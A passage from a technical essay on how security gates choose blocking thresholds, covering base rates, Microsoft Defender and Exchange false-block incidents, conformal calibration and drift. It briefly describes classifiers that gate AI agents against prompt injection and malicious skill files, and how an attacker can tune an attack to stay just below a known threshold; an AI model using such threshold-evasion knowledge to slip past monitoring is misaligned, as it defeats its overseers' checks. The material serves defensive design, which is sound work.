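| 0.1% | 2% | 18% | 63% |
| 0.01% | 0.2% | 2% | 10% |

To keep the share of interrupted 200-action sessions below 5%, the gate would need a rate of about 1 in 3,900 per action.

Real classifiers violate the independence assumption, because a model that misjudges a command today will probably misjudge the same command tomorrow. The average is still 0.8 false blocks per 200-action session, but the blocks are concentrated in fewer sessions. In an extreme case, 4% of sessions might contain 20 false blocks each and the others none. Far fewer sessions are then interrupted than the 55% expected under independence, but the people in the affected sessions can hardly work. A survey average across all users would barely show the problem.

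### Who gets blocked

Begovic and colleagues found a similar concentration when they tested their ransomware gate on seven kinds of ordinary program, including ls, which lists files, grep, which searches them, and a disk benchmark that only reads. The false blocks came mainly from the archiver tar, the copying tool rsync, the compiler gcc, and Python when it creates a virtual environment, a folder with its own copy of the packages a project needs. The false-block rate was about 0.5–1% for the rules and 1–2% for the model.

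All four touch many files quickly, as ransomware does. When rsync updates a backup, for example, it renames and deletes files and changes their permissions. Such work produces bursts of calls to the kernel functions that release file locks and notify other programs of changed files.

None of the four programs scored above 0.08 in the runs with published scores, far below the blocking threshold of 0.50. But the gate removes write access after a single score above the threshold, so one short burst of high-scoring activity can stop a program that looked harmless in a test.

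The average also understates the burden on developers and system administrators, who run these programs all day. Someone who mostly edits documents might never see a false block. If each of the seven kinds of program had an equal share of the activity, and all the false blocks came from these four, an overall rate of 1–2% would mean about 2–3.5% for the four.

Begovic and colleagues consider these errors reasonable because the activity does show signs of fast encryption and the model has no other information. Their explanation is fair, and it implies that more training on the same measurements may not help much, since those measurements mostly lack the information needed to tell a backup from an attack.

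### What a refusal does to a running program

The team compares missed ransomware, which can permanently destroy data, with "the annoyance of a benign block". Annoyance may be the right word when the block stops a program before it starts, because the user sees a message, complains and tries again. But a program that loses its permission halfway through a job can leave unfinished or inconsistent work behind.

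Linux normally checks whether a program may change a file when the program opens it. Programmers expect that a later write might fail because the disk is full, but seldom because permission has been withdrawn. SELinux checks permission again at every write, so it can refuse access at a point where many programs don't handle the refusal well.

The effect of losing write access during a task depends on the program. With tar, the archive ends partway through and is probably unusable. With rsync, the backup holds new versions of some files and old versions of others, although running it again should finish the job. A build can stop with an unfinished file that a later build treats as complete, which leads to a confusing error elsewhere. A half-created Python environment still exists as a folder, so a script that checks only for the folder will treat the installation as successful.

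A false block can also destroy existing data that the gate was meant to protect. Some programs save a document by emptying the old file and then writing the new contents. If the block takes effect in between, the old contents are gone and the program can't write the new ones. Programs that write a temporary file first and then replace the old file with it avoid this. If a block interrupts a backup, a script that deletes last week's archive without checking that this week's is complete can lose both.

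The prototype withdraws write access only to non-temporary user files. A compiler that keeps its intermediate results in a temporary folder could therefore run for an hour and fail when it saves the final product. The user would see "permission denied" on her own folder, with no sign that a ransomware model caused it. The refusal is recorded in the system logs, which most users never open.

### A rule that deleted shortcuts

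A gate does more damage when it removes something instead of just blocking an action, as Microsoft Defender, the security software that comes with Windows, did on 13 January 2023. Defender's attack surface reduction rules stop kinds of behaviour that attackers often use. One of these rules stops macros, the small programs inside Office documents, from calling Windows system functions.

According to a Microsoft notice reposted by the email security company AppRiver, the problem began at 08:51 UTC, after an update. AppRiver (2023) also relayed that the fault could affect any application's shortcuts, although the rule is about Office. *Recovering from Attack Surface Reduction rule shortcut deletions* (Woodgate, 2023) gives Microsoft's explanation that four versions of Defender's detection data contained incorrect logic for this rule. Defender deleted files that matched the incorrect logic, mostly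 the shortcuts that people click to start programs. Woodgate does not mention a machine-learning model.

TechSpot's *Microsoft Defender update kills Start Menu shortcuts and program files on Windows* reported that programs such as Chrome, Firefox, Slack and Adobe Acrobat lost their shortcuts. Microsoft released a corrected update a day later, but it did not restore them. Microsoft also published scripts to recreate the shortcuts for many of the affected programs, and revised the scripts repeatedly over the following days. ITPro's *Microsoft releases scripts to restore shortcuts deleted in faulty Windows Defender update* reported that some administrators had trouble with the scripts and wrote their own.

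Only customers who had set the rule to block lost files. For those who ran it in audit mode, in which Defender records what it would have blocked, the same faulty logic produced a log entry.

### Email that never arrived

Exchange Online, Microsoft's hosted email service for organisations, has held back legitimate mail in a series of incidents. Microsoft attributed some to a machine-learning model and others to a rule, which makes them useful to compare.

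From 22 to 24 April 2025, Microsoft's email service marked legitimate messages as spam, particularly those with links to Adobe. Microsoft said its machine-learning model had classified them as similar to spam, according to TechRadar's *Microsoft fixes annoying bug which marked Adobe emails as spam*. Less than a day later, the service began marking legitimate messages from Gmail as spam.

The Gmail incident, EX1064599, began on 25 April at 09:24 UTC. Microsoft again explained that the model had mistaken legitimate messages for spam because they resembled messages from spam attacks. The incident lasted about six days, until Microsoft reverted to the previous version of the model and announced on 1 May that this had worked. Digitpatrox's *Microsoft fixes Exchange Online bug flagging Gmail emails as spam* reproduces these statements, and BornCity's *Exchange Online* (2025) gives the same cause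 and remedy.

Meanwhile, the incident confused administrators. On Microsoft's support forum, janakkhadka (2025), in *Gmail Emails Randomly Quarantined in Microsoft 365 with High Confidence Phish*, described a Gmail message that reached one recipient but went into quarantine, a holding area outside the mailbox, for another. The incident did not at first appear on this administrator's service status page. Other accounts describe the messages going to the junk folder. Hiroshima University's *M365 Service Status* (2025), a log of Microsoft's notices, lists the incident under a title that mentions both spam marking and quarantine. The difference matters because recipients can find messages in the junk folder, but few people think to look in quarantine.

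The February 2026 incident, EX1227432, lasted longer, about seven and a half days. Microsoft's closing notice, *EX1227432* (2026), dates it from 00:26 UTC on 5 February to 14:00 UTC on 12 February. The preliminary cause was that Microsoft had updated a rule about web addresses in messages to catch more sophisticated spam and phishing (messages that try to trick people into revealing passwords or other secrets). During the incident, Microsoft pointed to "ever-evolving criteria" for suspicious messages, as quoted in *Microsoft's Exchange Online quarantines legitimate emails mistakenly flagged as phishing* (Okemwa, 2026).

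IBTimes UK's *Microsoft's Own Anti-Phishing System Has Been Blocking Legitimate Business Emails* reported that messages with links to services like Dropbox, including invoices and contract renewals, were quarantined. The service had classed them as "high confidence phishing", a label that overrides most of the exceptions an organisation can set, and administrators found that allowing trusted senders made no difference. They could release messages by hand, but this was slow, and Microsoft's own attempt to release them ran into a fault. Microsoft later said the held messages had been delivered.

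In a more recent case, on 4 September 2026, email to and from outside organisations slowed down for about seven hours. IsDown's *Users may experience delays sending and receiving email messages from external domains* (2026) preserves Microsoft's updates from that day. About three hours in, engineers traced the delays to the enforcement of an anti-spam model, which was limiting how much mail the service accepted. They exempted the affected senders and disabled the model. When some organisations still reported delays, the engineers found and disabled a separate anti-spam rule that was also triggering by mistake.

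Here the service answered some sending servers with "Server busy" instead of quarantining their messages. Servers normally try again later after this temporary error, so most mail eventually arrived. But password resets and login codes can expire before they arrive, according to *Microsoft resolves Exchange Online external email delays* (2026) by Suped, a company that sells email monitoring.

| Incident | Duration | Cause according to Microsoft | Effect on legitimate items |
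|---|---|---|---|
| Defender, January 2023 | About a day until the corrected update | Incorrect logic in a rule | Deleted; users had to recreate them |
| Adobe mail, April 2025 | 2 days | Machine-learning model | Marked as spam |
| Gmail, April–May 2025 | 6 days | Machine-learning model | Junk folder or quarantine |
| Mail with links, February 2026 | 7.5 days | Updated rule for web addresses | Quarantine; delivered later |
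| External mail, September 2026 | 7 hours | Anti-spam model, then a separate rule | Delayed; senders retried |

Rules caused both the longest and the most destructive of these incidents, so the incidents don't support the idea that rules are safe and models are not. Microsoft didn't publish how many messages the email incidents affected, so outsiders can't calculate false-positive rates from them. The list also includes only incidents large enough to announce, so it would miss a model that misjudges a few senders every day.

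An engineer can find, read and correct an updated rule for web addresses, but "similarity to spam" describes how such a model works in general and doesn't identify a line to change. Microsoft's engineers reverted to the previous model, which presumably also undid any improvements in the new version. Reverting is quick once someone decides to do it, but the Gmail incident still took six days.

### One update, everyone's problem

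In the incidents, false blocks seem to arrive in bursts rather than at the steady rate assumed in the base-rate calculation, because vendors send the same model or rule to all their customers. When Microsoft changed its model for filtering outgoing spam in December 2024, it described the affected users as those under the default policy who sent mail outside their organisation. AppRiver's *Users' outbound Exchange Online email messages may be incorrectly flagged as spam* (2024) reproduces the notice.

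The company with a million program launches a day and a false-positive rate of 1 in 100,000 has about 3,650 false blocks a year. Spread evenly, that is ten a day, which a help desk can deal with one at a time. A gate that makes no mistakes for 364 days and blocks 3,650 launches of the payroll program on the remaining day has the same yearly rate. The yearly rate is therefore a poor guide to the worst day, and a test before the update will miss the problem unless it includes the affected program. A breakdown can have a similar effect. In 2025, a fault at the internet company Cloudflare left visitors with a bot score of zero, which some customers' rules treated as a sign of a bot.

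### Switching protection off

People who lose work to a gate look for ways around it, and the quickest is to stop it from blocking. This was the recommended workaround during the Defender incident. TechSpot reported that administrators could move the rule to audit mode, and once the corrected update was available, Woodgate told them they could safely return it to block mode. If an organisation missed the second message or no longer trusted the rule, the rule would still log attacks but not block them.

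In 2013 attackers stole customers' credit card data from the American retailer Target by installing malware in its network. *99% False Positives* (Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic, 2022) recounts that Target had bought a $1.6 million malware detection system from FireEye a few months earlier. The system detected the malware, and Target's monitoring team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. The system could also have deleted the malware automatically, but Target's security staff had disabled that function. According to the paper, disabling it is not unusual, because most monitoring teams have seen too many false alarms and avoid automatic decisions that might disrupt the business.

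A classifier that catches 99% of attacks in a laboratory protects customers only if they leave blocking on, so its real protection is hard to judge from test results. A vendor who lowers the miss rate by accepting more false blocks may protect fewer people if more customers then turn blocking off.

### Exemptions that stay

A less drastic answer is to exempt whatever the gate keeps blocking. During the Gmail incident, Microsoft mentioned that administrators and users could have created their own rules to let the messages through. Such a rule fixes the problem quickly, but it caused no visible trouble once Microsoft had restored the old model, so nothing prompted anyone to remove it. Anyone could then send spam from a Gmail account to an organisation that had kept the rule, with less chance of detection.

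Small exemptions add up because false blocks lead people to add them and almost nothing leads people to remove them. Saltzer and Schroeder described this pattern for permissions in 1975, observing that people notice when access is wrongly refused but not when it is wrongly granted.

Begovic and colleagues limit the damage from exemptions by tying each one to a user, a program and a folder. They argue that an attacker who takes over an exempt program still cannot encrypt anything outside that folder, and their tests support this. But one tested exemption allowed a user to run the encryption tool OpenSSL anywhere in her home folder. Ransomware running under her account could presumably use OpenSSL to encrypt the same files, which are the ones she would pay to get back.

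By contrast, Microsoft ignores most exemptions set by customers when it classifies a message as "high confidence phishing". This keeps an old rule for a trusted sender from letting phishing through. In February 2026 it also meant that administrators who knew a message was legitimate had to wait for Microsoft or release it by hand.

### When analysts stop believing alarms

Many organisations have a security operations centre, a team of analysts who review alarms and decide what to do. False blocks reach them too, as alarms or as complaints from users. Axelsson worried about how analysts would react to false alarms, but he found no experiments on computer security, so he relied on research into operators of power stations, paper mills and ships. He concluded that most people would lose faith in a device long before half of its alarms were false. He also noted advice from 1948 that a burglar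 should try to get past an ordinary alarm system during normal working hours, when the guards are used to false alarms.

Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners and interviewed 21 in seven security operations centres, most of them in Britain. Fourteen of the 20 surveyed agreed that their tools often raise false alarms, and 12 found the number of alerts overwhelming. One interviewee put the share of false positives at 99% and said the team still had to look at all of them. The sample is small and the researchers recruited it through their own contacts, so the figures are only a rough guide.

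The interviews also showed that most of the alarms in that 99% were benign triggers, in which the tool correctly recognised the pattern it was set to detect but the activity was legitimate. One analyst described a customer whose sales of "drop tables", a kind of folding table, set off an alarm for database attacks, because "drop table" is also a command that deletes data from a database. The team could not switch the rule off, because real attackers use the same words.

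The distinction helps people improve a classifier. A tool that reports an attack where nothing resembles one needs better detection, while the furniture shop's tool needs information about what the shop sells. The distinction doesn't matter to the shop once the tool blocks actions. A false alarm about a sale wastes a minute of an analyst's time, but a tool that blocked under the same rule would refuse the order.

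Alahmadi and colleagues found that analysts trust alarms less when the tool gives no reason for them, and that constantly checking alarms can lead to burnout and indifference. Only two of the 20 people surveyed used machine-learning tools. The reasons analysts gave in interviews included false alarms, doubts about vendors' claims and a lack of historical training data. Kokulu and colleagues had earlier found that analysts did not consider false positives a major problem. Alahmadi and colleagues suspect that the two findings conflict partly because people mean different things by "false positive".

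The base rate also limits how well analysts can correct the gate's mistakes afterwards. Suppose that analysts review all 10,010 blocks from the first example and correctly judge 80% of the attacks and 80% of the legitimate programs. They recognise eight of the ten attacks but also confirm about 2,000 false blocks as attacks, so more than 99% of the blocks they confirm are still wrong.

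## How should the blocking threshold be chosen?

The blocking threshold sets a gate's balance between false blocks and misses. Designers choose it in two main ways. They can weight each kind of mistake by its harm and pick the threshold with the lowest expected harm, or they can set the highest false-positive rate that users will tolerate and accept the resulting miss rate.

### Putting a price on each mistake

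Suppose an action is harmful with probability p, a false block costs C_FP and a miss costs C_FN. Blocking the action is a mistake with probability 1 − p, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × C_FP. Allowing it has an expected cost of p × C_FN. Blocking is therefore cheaper when

p × C_FN > (1 − p) × C_FP

which rearranges to

p > C_FP / (C_FP + C_FN)

The threshold depends only on the ratio between the cost of a miss and the cost of a false block. If a miss costs 99 times as much, the gate should block any action with more than a 1% chance of being harmful, even though nearly all the actions just above that threshold are legitimate. Counting a benefit for each correct block adds that benefit to the denominator and lowers the threshold a little further.

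The rule is simple, but the costs it needs are hard to find. *Imbalanced classification* (2020), a review of methods for data in which one class is rare, lists this as a drawback, along with the lack of any explicit cap on the false-positive rate. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati had this problem when they compared ways of deciding access requests on a policy they had written themselves. They looked for the lowest-cost system that wrongly granted at most 2% of the requests it should refuse. The best system changed five times as the cost of passing a legitimate request to a person rose from zero to 0.21 times the cost of refusing it outright. They had no data on the real ratio, so they declined to publish a single cost figure.

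### The ransomware gate's own weights

Begovic and colleagues did put weights on the mistakes of their ransomware gate, based on their experience of responding to incidents. They score the gate's performance as

utility = 10 × correct blocks − 50 × misses − 1 × false blocks

Blocking an attack instead of missing it gains 60 points, and blocking a legitimate action loses one. If p is the probability that an action is an attack, the gate should block when 60p > 1 − p, which means when p is above 1/61, or about 1.6%.

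The team instead set the threshold at 0.50 because it had the highest utility of the three values they tried. That result does not follow from their figures. If the gate catches a share r of attacks, the average score per attack is 10r − 50(1 − r) points, minus one point for each false block per attack. The number of false blocks per attack is r × (1 − precision) / precision.

| Threshold | Precision | Share of attacks caught | Published utility | Utility per attack, recalculated |
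|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | 0.95 | 0.99 | 1,920 | 9.35 |
| 0.50 | 0.97 | 0.97 | 1,950 | 8.17 |
| 0.70 | 0.99 | 0.90 | 1,680 | 3.99 |

Of the three thresholds, 0.30 is the best under the team's weights. At 0.50, the classifier misses two more attacks in every hundred than at 0.30, which adds 120 penalty points, and makes about two fewer false blocks, which removes two.

The published figures are rounded medians of three runs, so the numbers in one row may come from different runs. This could explain some of the discrepancy, but probably not all of it. Dividing the published utilities by the recalculated ones gives about 205, 239 and 421 attacks, but the number of attacks in a test should not change with the threshold.

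The ranking also depends on how common attacks are. If half the cases in the threshold test were attacks, as in Begovic and colleagues' dataset, the published figures would imply false-positive rates of about 5.2%, 3.0% and 0.9%. Applying the team's weights to other base rates gives the following results.

| Share of actions that are attacks | Best choice |
|---|---|
| More than 1 in 55 | 0.30 |
| 1 in 55 to 1 in 200 | 0.50 |
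| 1 in 200 to 1 in 5,900 | 0.70 |
| Less than 1 in 5,900 | Allow everything, or use a threshold above 0.70 |

If one action in 100,000 is an attack, even a threshold of 0.70 causes about 900 false blocks for each attack. The false blocks lose about 900 points and stopping an attack gains only 60, so blocking at this threshold does more harm than good under these weights. An organisation that finds this conclusion absurd has probably given missed attacks too little weight.

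### What a score of 0.99 means

The cost rule needs the probability that an action is harmful, and a classifier's score usually isn't one. A model trained on data that is half harmful learns to estimate the chance of harm in a world where half of all actions are harmful. Bayes' rule corrects for this. It is easiest to write with odds, meaning the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it is false. For a score s from a model trained on balanced data and a base rate b,

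odds of harm = s / (1 − s) × b / (1 − b)

On balanced data, a score of 0.99 corresponds to odds of 99 to 1 that an action is harmful. If only one action in 100,000 is harmful, the odds become 99 × 0.00001, so an action with that score has about a 0.1% chance of being harmful.

The same formula converts the 1/61 rule into a threshold on the score.

| Base rate | Score at which the expected cost of allowing exceeds that of blocking |
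|---|---|
| 1 in 2 | 0.016 |
| 1 in 100 | 0.62 |
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.94 |
| 1 in 10,000 | 0.994 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 0.9994 |

All the real ransomware in the team's tests scored 0.98 or 0.99, but a gate that followed the team's weights exactly would let all of it through if one action in 100,000 were an attack.

The designer can raise the base rate of attacks by having the gate check only programs from untrusted sources, such as a downloads folder. Under these weights, a score of 0.98 would justify a block once more than about one in 2,900 of the checked actions was an attack.

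The correction assumes that the scores are accurate probabilities on balanced data, and that harmful and legitimate actions look the same in use as they did in training. Often neither is true. In *PARALLAX*, Fokou (2026) tested a gate for AI agents whose classifier was trained to detect prompt injection, which is text written to take control of a language model. With the gate at its strictest setting, the classifier labelled 14 of 50 legitimate actions, such as writing a file or sending an email, as attacks with a confidence of 1.00. A score of exactly 1 has infinite odds, so no correction for the base rate can lower it.

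Engineers can recalibrate scores against labelled examples. Temperature scaling stretches or compresses all the scores by a single factor, and isotonic regression replaces them with the frequency of harm observed at each level. Neither method ranks a harmful action above a legitimate one that scored higher, so recalibration helps the designer choose a threshold but does not make the classifier better at telling harmful actions from legitimate ones.

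### Capping the false-positive rate

The alternative is to fix the highest acceptable false-positive rate, α, and then catch as many attacks as possible within it. Statisticians call this the Neyman–Pearson approach. The designer doesn't need to know the cost of a miss or the base rate, and can work out α from the number of false blocks the organisation can handle. For the company with a million program launches a day, a limit of ten false blocks a day means an α of one in 100,000.

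Choosing the lowest threshold that blocks at most a fraction α of a sample of legitimate actions does not reliably keep the true false-positive rate at or below α. In *Neyman-Pearson (NP) Classification Algorithms and NP Receiver Operating Characteristics (NP-ROC)*, Tong, Feng and Li (2016) applied this method to 1,000 simulated datasets with α set to 5%. About half of the resulting thresholds had a true false-positive rate above 5%, because the method fits the threshold to random variation in one sample. Cross-validation, which averages over several splits of the data, did no better.

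The method starts with a set of legitimate actions that the model never saw in training. The designer sorts these by score and treats each score as a possible threshold. For each threshold, a formula gives an upper limit on the probability that the true false-positive rate exceeds α. The designer then chooses the lowest threshold for which this limit is at most δ, for example 5%.

The strictest choice available is the highest score in the set. It breaks the cap only if none of the n actions came from the highest-scoring share α of all legitimate actions, which happens with probability (1 − α)^n. The method therefore needs

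n ≥ log δ / log(1 − α)

legitimate actions, a minimum that *Neyman-Pearson classification* (2018) also states. For a 5% cap with 95% confidence, this is 59 actions.

Conformal calibration is a related method with a weaker guarantee. It also uses n legitimate actions that were not used in training. For each new action, the gate counts how many of these scored at least as high, adds one, and divides by n + 1. It blocks the action if the result is α or less. With 999 calibration actions and a cap of 1%, the gate blocks a new action only if at most nine of them scored at least as high. A legitimate new action from the same source as the calibration actions is equally likely to take any place in the ranking of all 1,000, so its chance of being in the top ten and getting blocked is at most 1%.

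This guarantee holds on average across calibration sets. *Measuring the Conservatism of Latent Safety Filters for World Models* (2026), which applies the method to filters that refuse unsafe actions, stresses that the guarantee does not hold for every set. An unlucky set can produce a threshold that breaks the cap for as long as it is in use. The method of Tong and colleagues limits the chance of this to δ but needs about three times as many examples.

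| Cap on the false-positive rate | Fewest examples, conformal calibration | Fewest examples, 95% confidence in the threshold |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 19 | 59 |
| 1% | 99 | 299 |
| 0.1% | 999 | 2,995 |
| 1 in 100,000 | 99,999 | about 300,000 |

With fewer examples than the second column gives, a conformal gate never blocks anything.

Both methods work with any score, even one that is useless as a probability. *Proactive Routing to Interpretable Surrogates with Distribution-Free Safety Guarantees* makes this point, but adds that an overconfident score pushes the threshold to an extreme value, where chance variation in the calibration data affects it more. Both methods also assume that future legitimate actions resemble the calibration examples. Conformal calibration requires the examples and the new action to be exchangeable, meaning that every ordering of them is equally likely. Independent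 draws from one unchanging source meet this condition.

### What the cap costs in missed attacks

In *ConformalGuard*, Bista, Jadhav and colleagues (2026) measured how a 1% cap affected three phishing and spam classifiers. They trained one of them, a small language model called BERT, for the task. The other two were Claude Sonnet 4 and GPT-4o, general-purpose models that they only asked for a probability. Newer models have since replaced both. They calibrated on 2,000 legitimate emails and tested on about 8,000 emails.

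| Classifier | False-positive rate, ordinary threshold | Attacks caught | False-positive rate, conformal threshold | Attacks caught |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | 0.8% | 99.6% | 0.6% | 99.5% |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 4.0% | 93.8% | 0.8% | 87.5% |
| GPT-4o | 1.5% | 88.7% | 0.1% | 56.4% |

The two general-purpose models did worse mainly because they gave so few distinct scores. Across nearly 40,000 emails, Claude Sonnet 4 gave only 11 different scores and GPT-4o only 10, while BERT gave 1,176. A threshold cannot separate emails with identical scores. For GPT-4o, one possible threshold blocked 1.5% of legitimate emails and the next blocked 0.1%, so the 1% cap forced the choice of the second, which missed almost half of the attacks. Temperature scaling and isotonic regression changed nothing for these two models, because neither method can separate equal scores.

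Bista and colleagues then let GPT-4o vary its answers and averaged three of them for each email. This produced 105 different scores, and the conformal threshold caught 73.2% of attacks at a false-positive rate of 0.5%. They advise rejecting a classifier if it catches too few attacks at the required false-positive cap.

The method can also cap the miss rate if it is calibrated on harmful examples instead of legitimate ones. Jalil Sarghaleh and Hazrati did this for access requests, limiting the gate to granting at most 1% of improper requests. The gate met the limit on both real policies they tested, but it refused 70% of legitimate requests on one and 22% on the other. It also granted about 0.2% of the requests on their hard-deny list, because the limit applies to improper requests as a whole and not to each kind. A hard-deny rule after the gate blocked those requests.

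### How many clean trials a low rate requires

Product tests often use too few legitimate actions to show that a gate's false-positive rate is as low as it needs to be. At its default setting, Fokou's gate blocked none of 50 legitimate actions, which he reports as a false-positive rate of 0%. But a gate with a true rate of 5.8% would also block none of 50 independent legitimate actions one time in 20, so the test rules out only rates above about 6% at 95% confidence. At that rate, a gate would block about 12 of every 200 legitimate actions an agent takes.

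As a rule of thumb, n trials without an error rule out error rates above about 3/n. Certifying a false-block rate of at most one in 100,000 therefore takes about 300,000 trials without a false block, or about 474,000 if there is one false block.

The company with a million program launches a day could collect 300,000 launches in audit mode in about seven hours. But many would be repeat launches of the same few programs, which add little information about the others. A few launches might also be attacks. Attacks tend to score high, and at such a low cap only the highest scores determine the threshold, so two or three unnoticed attacks could push it above the scores of most real attacks. Someone should therefore review the highest-scoring actions before using the data, which is far less work than checking all 300,000.

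### One threshold for alerts and another for blocks

A gate can raise an alert at a lower score than the one at which it blocks. The cost rule extends to this case. Suppose an alert costs an amount a in analyst time, and a share h of the damage happens anyway before the analyst acts. The expected costs are then

- allow: p × C_FN
- alert: a + p × h × C_FN
- block: (1 − p) × C_FP

If a miss costs 50, a false block 1 and an alert 0.1 (invented figures), and analysts can prevent half of the damage after an alert, the gate should alert when the probability of harm is above 0.4% and block when it is above 3.5%. If analysts can prevent only a tenth of the damage, the two thresholds meet at about 2% and alerts are no longer worth sending. Ransomware that finishes within minutes is close to this case.

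*SkillGate* (Yang, Fu and colleagues, 2026) describes a gate with separate confidence thresholds for blocking and quarantine. It checks skill files, which teach AI coding agents how to do particular tasks and which attackers can fill with malicious instructions. Fixed patterns first pick out suspicious passages, then a language model labels the file and gives a confidence score. The gate blocks a file labelled malicious if the confidence is at least 0.7. It quarantines a suspicious file at 0.5 or above, and only warns about it below that.

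On 1,500 legitimate files, the classifier flagged an average of 17 (1.13%) per run over three runs. Under a policy of blocking only serious findings, about three of the 1,500 files (0.20%) would be blocked, and the other false positives would go to a reviewer without stopping a developer.

Yang and colleagues got the best F1 score with a confidence threshold of about 0.14, far below the default of 0.70. Lowering the threshold raised the share of malicious files caught from 76.9% to 82.4% and the false-positive rate from 1.13% to 1.33%. They found the 0.14 threshold using the test files, so it would probably perform worse on new ones. The test had one malicious file for every ten legitimate ones. If only one file in 1,000 were malicious, the lower threshold would flag about 36 more legitimate files for each additional malicious file it caught.

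Bista and colleagues define their levels by false-positive rate. Their system lets an analyst review an email if it ranks among the most suspicious 10% of legitimate mail, sends it to a specialist at 1%, and blocks it at 0.5%. In their example, a security team handles 50,000 emails a day, of which 1% are phishing. At the rates measured for BERT, about 4,800 legitimate emails a day would go to a person for review or be blocked, with blocks accounting for about 150 of them, so a cap that sounds strict as a percentage can still create too much work for the team.

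### Thresholds that fail on new data

A threshold is valid only for the kind of data it was set on. *The Entanglement Wall* (Schwarz, 2026) demonstrates this with probes, small classifiers that read a language model's internal activity to detect harmful requests. Schwarz trained probes for five models on clearly harmful and clearly harmless requests, and set each threshold to catch about 95% of the harmful ones. On XSTest, a collection of harmless requests that sound dangerous, the probes blocked between 0% and 1.2% of requests.

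He then applied the same thresholds to 70 pairs of requests. The two requests in each pair shared a topic and had similar wording, but one was harmful and the other legitimate, such as deploying a piece of malware and analysing it after an attack. The probes still caught 94–100% of the harmful requests, but they also blocked 69–99% of the legitimate ones.

Choosing a new threshold helped only partly. When Schwarz chose thresholds from some of the pairs and tested them on others, the miss rate and false-positive rate still averaged 23–33%, because the scores of harmful and legitimate requests overlapped too much for any single threshold to separate them. Other types of classifier trained on the same data blocked at most 21% of the legitimate requests but caught only 20–67% of the harmful ones. Classifiers trained directly on such pairs had an average error of 4–11%.

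The pairs are synthetic, and Schwarz selected them to be difficult, so most users would see far fewer false blocks than this. But security researchers and incident responders send requests like these every day.

Bista and colleagues found a milder version of the problem. They calibrated BERT with legitimate emails from Enron and tested it on legitimate emails from SpamAssassin, a collection for testing spam filters. The false-positive rate was 2.1%, against a cap of 1%.

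### Thresholds that decay

Software also changes after the designer sets the threshold, as developers release versions with new behaviour and attackers change their tools. *TESSERACT* (Pendlebury, Pierazzi and colleagues, 2019) showed the effect on Android malware classifiers. Earlier evaluations had often mixed old and new apps in training and testing, so models were trained on apps newer than some of those they were tested on. When the researchers trained published classifiers on older apps and tested them on later ones, performance was well below the original results and declined over time.

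If the false-positive rate is capped at α on the calibration data, a change in legitimate actions can raise it to at most α + ε, as Bista and colleagues note. Here ε is the total variation distance between the calibration data and current legitimate actions, which is the largest difference in any event's probability between the two. If a company introduces a new payroll program that accounts for 1% of all launches, ε is at least 1%, and the classifier could block all of the program's launches. The false-positive rate could then reach about twice a cap of 1%, but about a thousand times a cap of one in 100,000. The strictest caps can therefore be exceeded by the largest factor, which fits the pattern of vendors' updates that suddenly block a legitimate program everywhere.

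The classifier can also change. Yang and colleagues ran their gate three times over three weeks on the same files with the same thresholds, and it flagged 7, 24 and 20 legitimate files. They attribute the variation to randomness in the hosted language model and perhaps to an update by its provider. Calibrating such a gate once therefore doesn't guarantee how it will behave next month.

Bista and colleagues recommend freezing the model, collecting fresh legitimate examples, and recalculating the threshold after every change to the model or its instructions. Adaptive conformal inference instead adjusts the threshold continually as errors are discovered, and it bounds the long-run average error. It works better for false blocks than for misses, which often go unreported, and it does not limit the errors on any single day.

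### An opponent who knows the threshold

The calculations so far assume that attack scores are fixed. A skilled attacker can change an attack to stay just below the threshold, though this usually makes the attack less effective. For example, ransomware can encrypt files more slowly. The threshold then mainly limits how much damage an attacker can do undetected, and the miss rate on old attacks may be a poor measure of that damage.

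Game theory treats the threshold as a choice that the attacker responds to. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of Adversarial Classification* (Dritsoula, Loiseau and Musacchio, 2017) models an attacker who weighs the gain from an attack against the loss from being detected, and a defender who weighs detection against false alarms. In such games, the defender often does best by choosing at random among several thresholds.

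An example with invented numbers shows why. An attacker can encrypt data quickly, which both a high and a low threshold would catch, or slowly, which only the low threshold would catch. If a slow attack succeeds, the attacker gains 20 and the defender loses 20. If an attack fails, the attacker loses 20, because the tools and the stolen account are exposed. With the low threshold, the defender loses 15 a day to additional false blocks.

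- If the defender always uses the high threshold, the attacker encrypts slowly, and the defender loses 20 a day.
- If the defender always uses the low threshold, every attack fails, so the attacker stays away, and the defender pays 15 a day.
- If the defender uses the low threshold on a random selection of slightly more than half of all days, a slow attack loses money on average. The attacker stays away, and the defender pays about 8 a day.

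Randomising works here because the attacker responds to the odds, loses something by being caught, and cannot find out which threshold applies today. If she loses nothing when an attack fails, she tries again until one gets through. If she can test the gate first, she waits for a day with the high threshold. Against attacks that never adapt, such as old malware that still circulates, randomising cannot beat the best fixed threshold, because its expected loss is an average of the expected losses of the thresholds it mixes.

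Randomness also makes decisions inconsistent for users. Bista and colleagues used random choices for a different purpose, to split groups of emails with the same score. GPT-4o then caught 80.0% of attacks instead of 56.4%, at a false-positive rate of 1.1%. But 17.2% of the decisions depended on the random draw, and repeating the process changed 7.0% of them. Users and help desk staff will find it hard to understand why a program runs one day and is blocked the next.

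### Different thresholds for different assets

The harm a mistake does depends on what the action affects, so one threshold for everything is rarely best. *How to handle mistakes while using AI to block attacks* (Bursztein, 2018) describes two opposite choices at Google. When someone who has lost access to an account tries to recover it, the classifier is strict, because admitting a hacker is worse than turning away the real owner. Gmail's spam filter is lenient, because people mind losing an important message more than deleting some spam. It sent 0.05% of good emails to the spam folder and let 0.1% of spam into the inbox. Bursztein uses "false positive" to mean a successful break-in in the first case but a good email marked as spam in the second.

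Begovic and colleagues propose multiplying the score by a weight for the file's sensitivity. With a limit of 0.50 and a weight of 2, the gate blocks at a score of 0.25. With a weight below 0.5, it never blocks, since the score cannot exceed 1. Under the cost rule, doubling the cost of a miss halves the odds at which blocking is justified, so a threshold of 0.50 falls only to about 0.33. Multiplying the score is easier to explain to administrators, but the weights don't correspond to costs.

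The blocking threshold should depend on reversibility as much as on importance. If a miss does 50 times as much harm as a false block, the gate should block any action whose probability of being harmful is above about 2%. If backups reduce that ratio to 5, the threshold rises to about 17%. It also rises to about 17% if the harm from a miss is unchanged but a false block does ten times as much harm, perhaps because it would interrupt the restoration of a database. Bista and colleagues let their system block on its own only when someone can undo the block.

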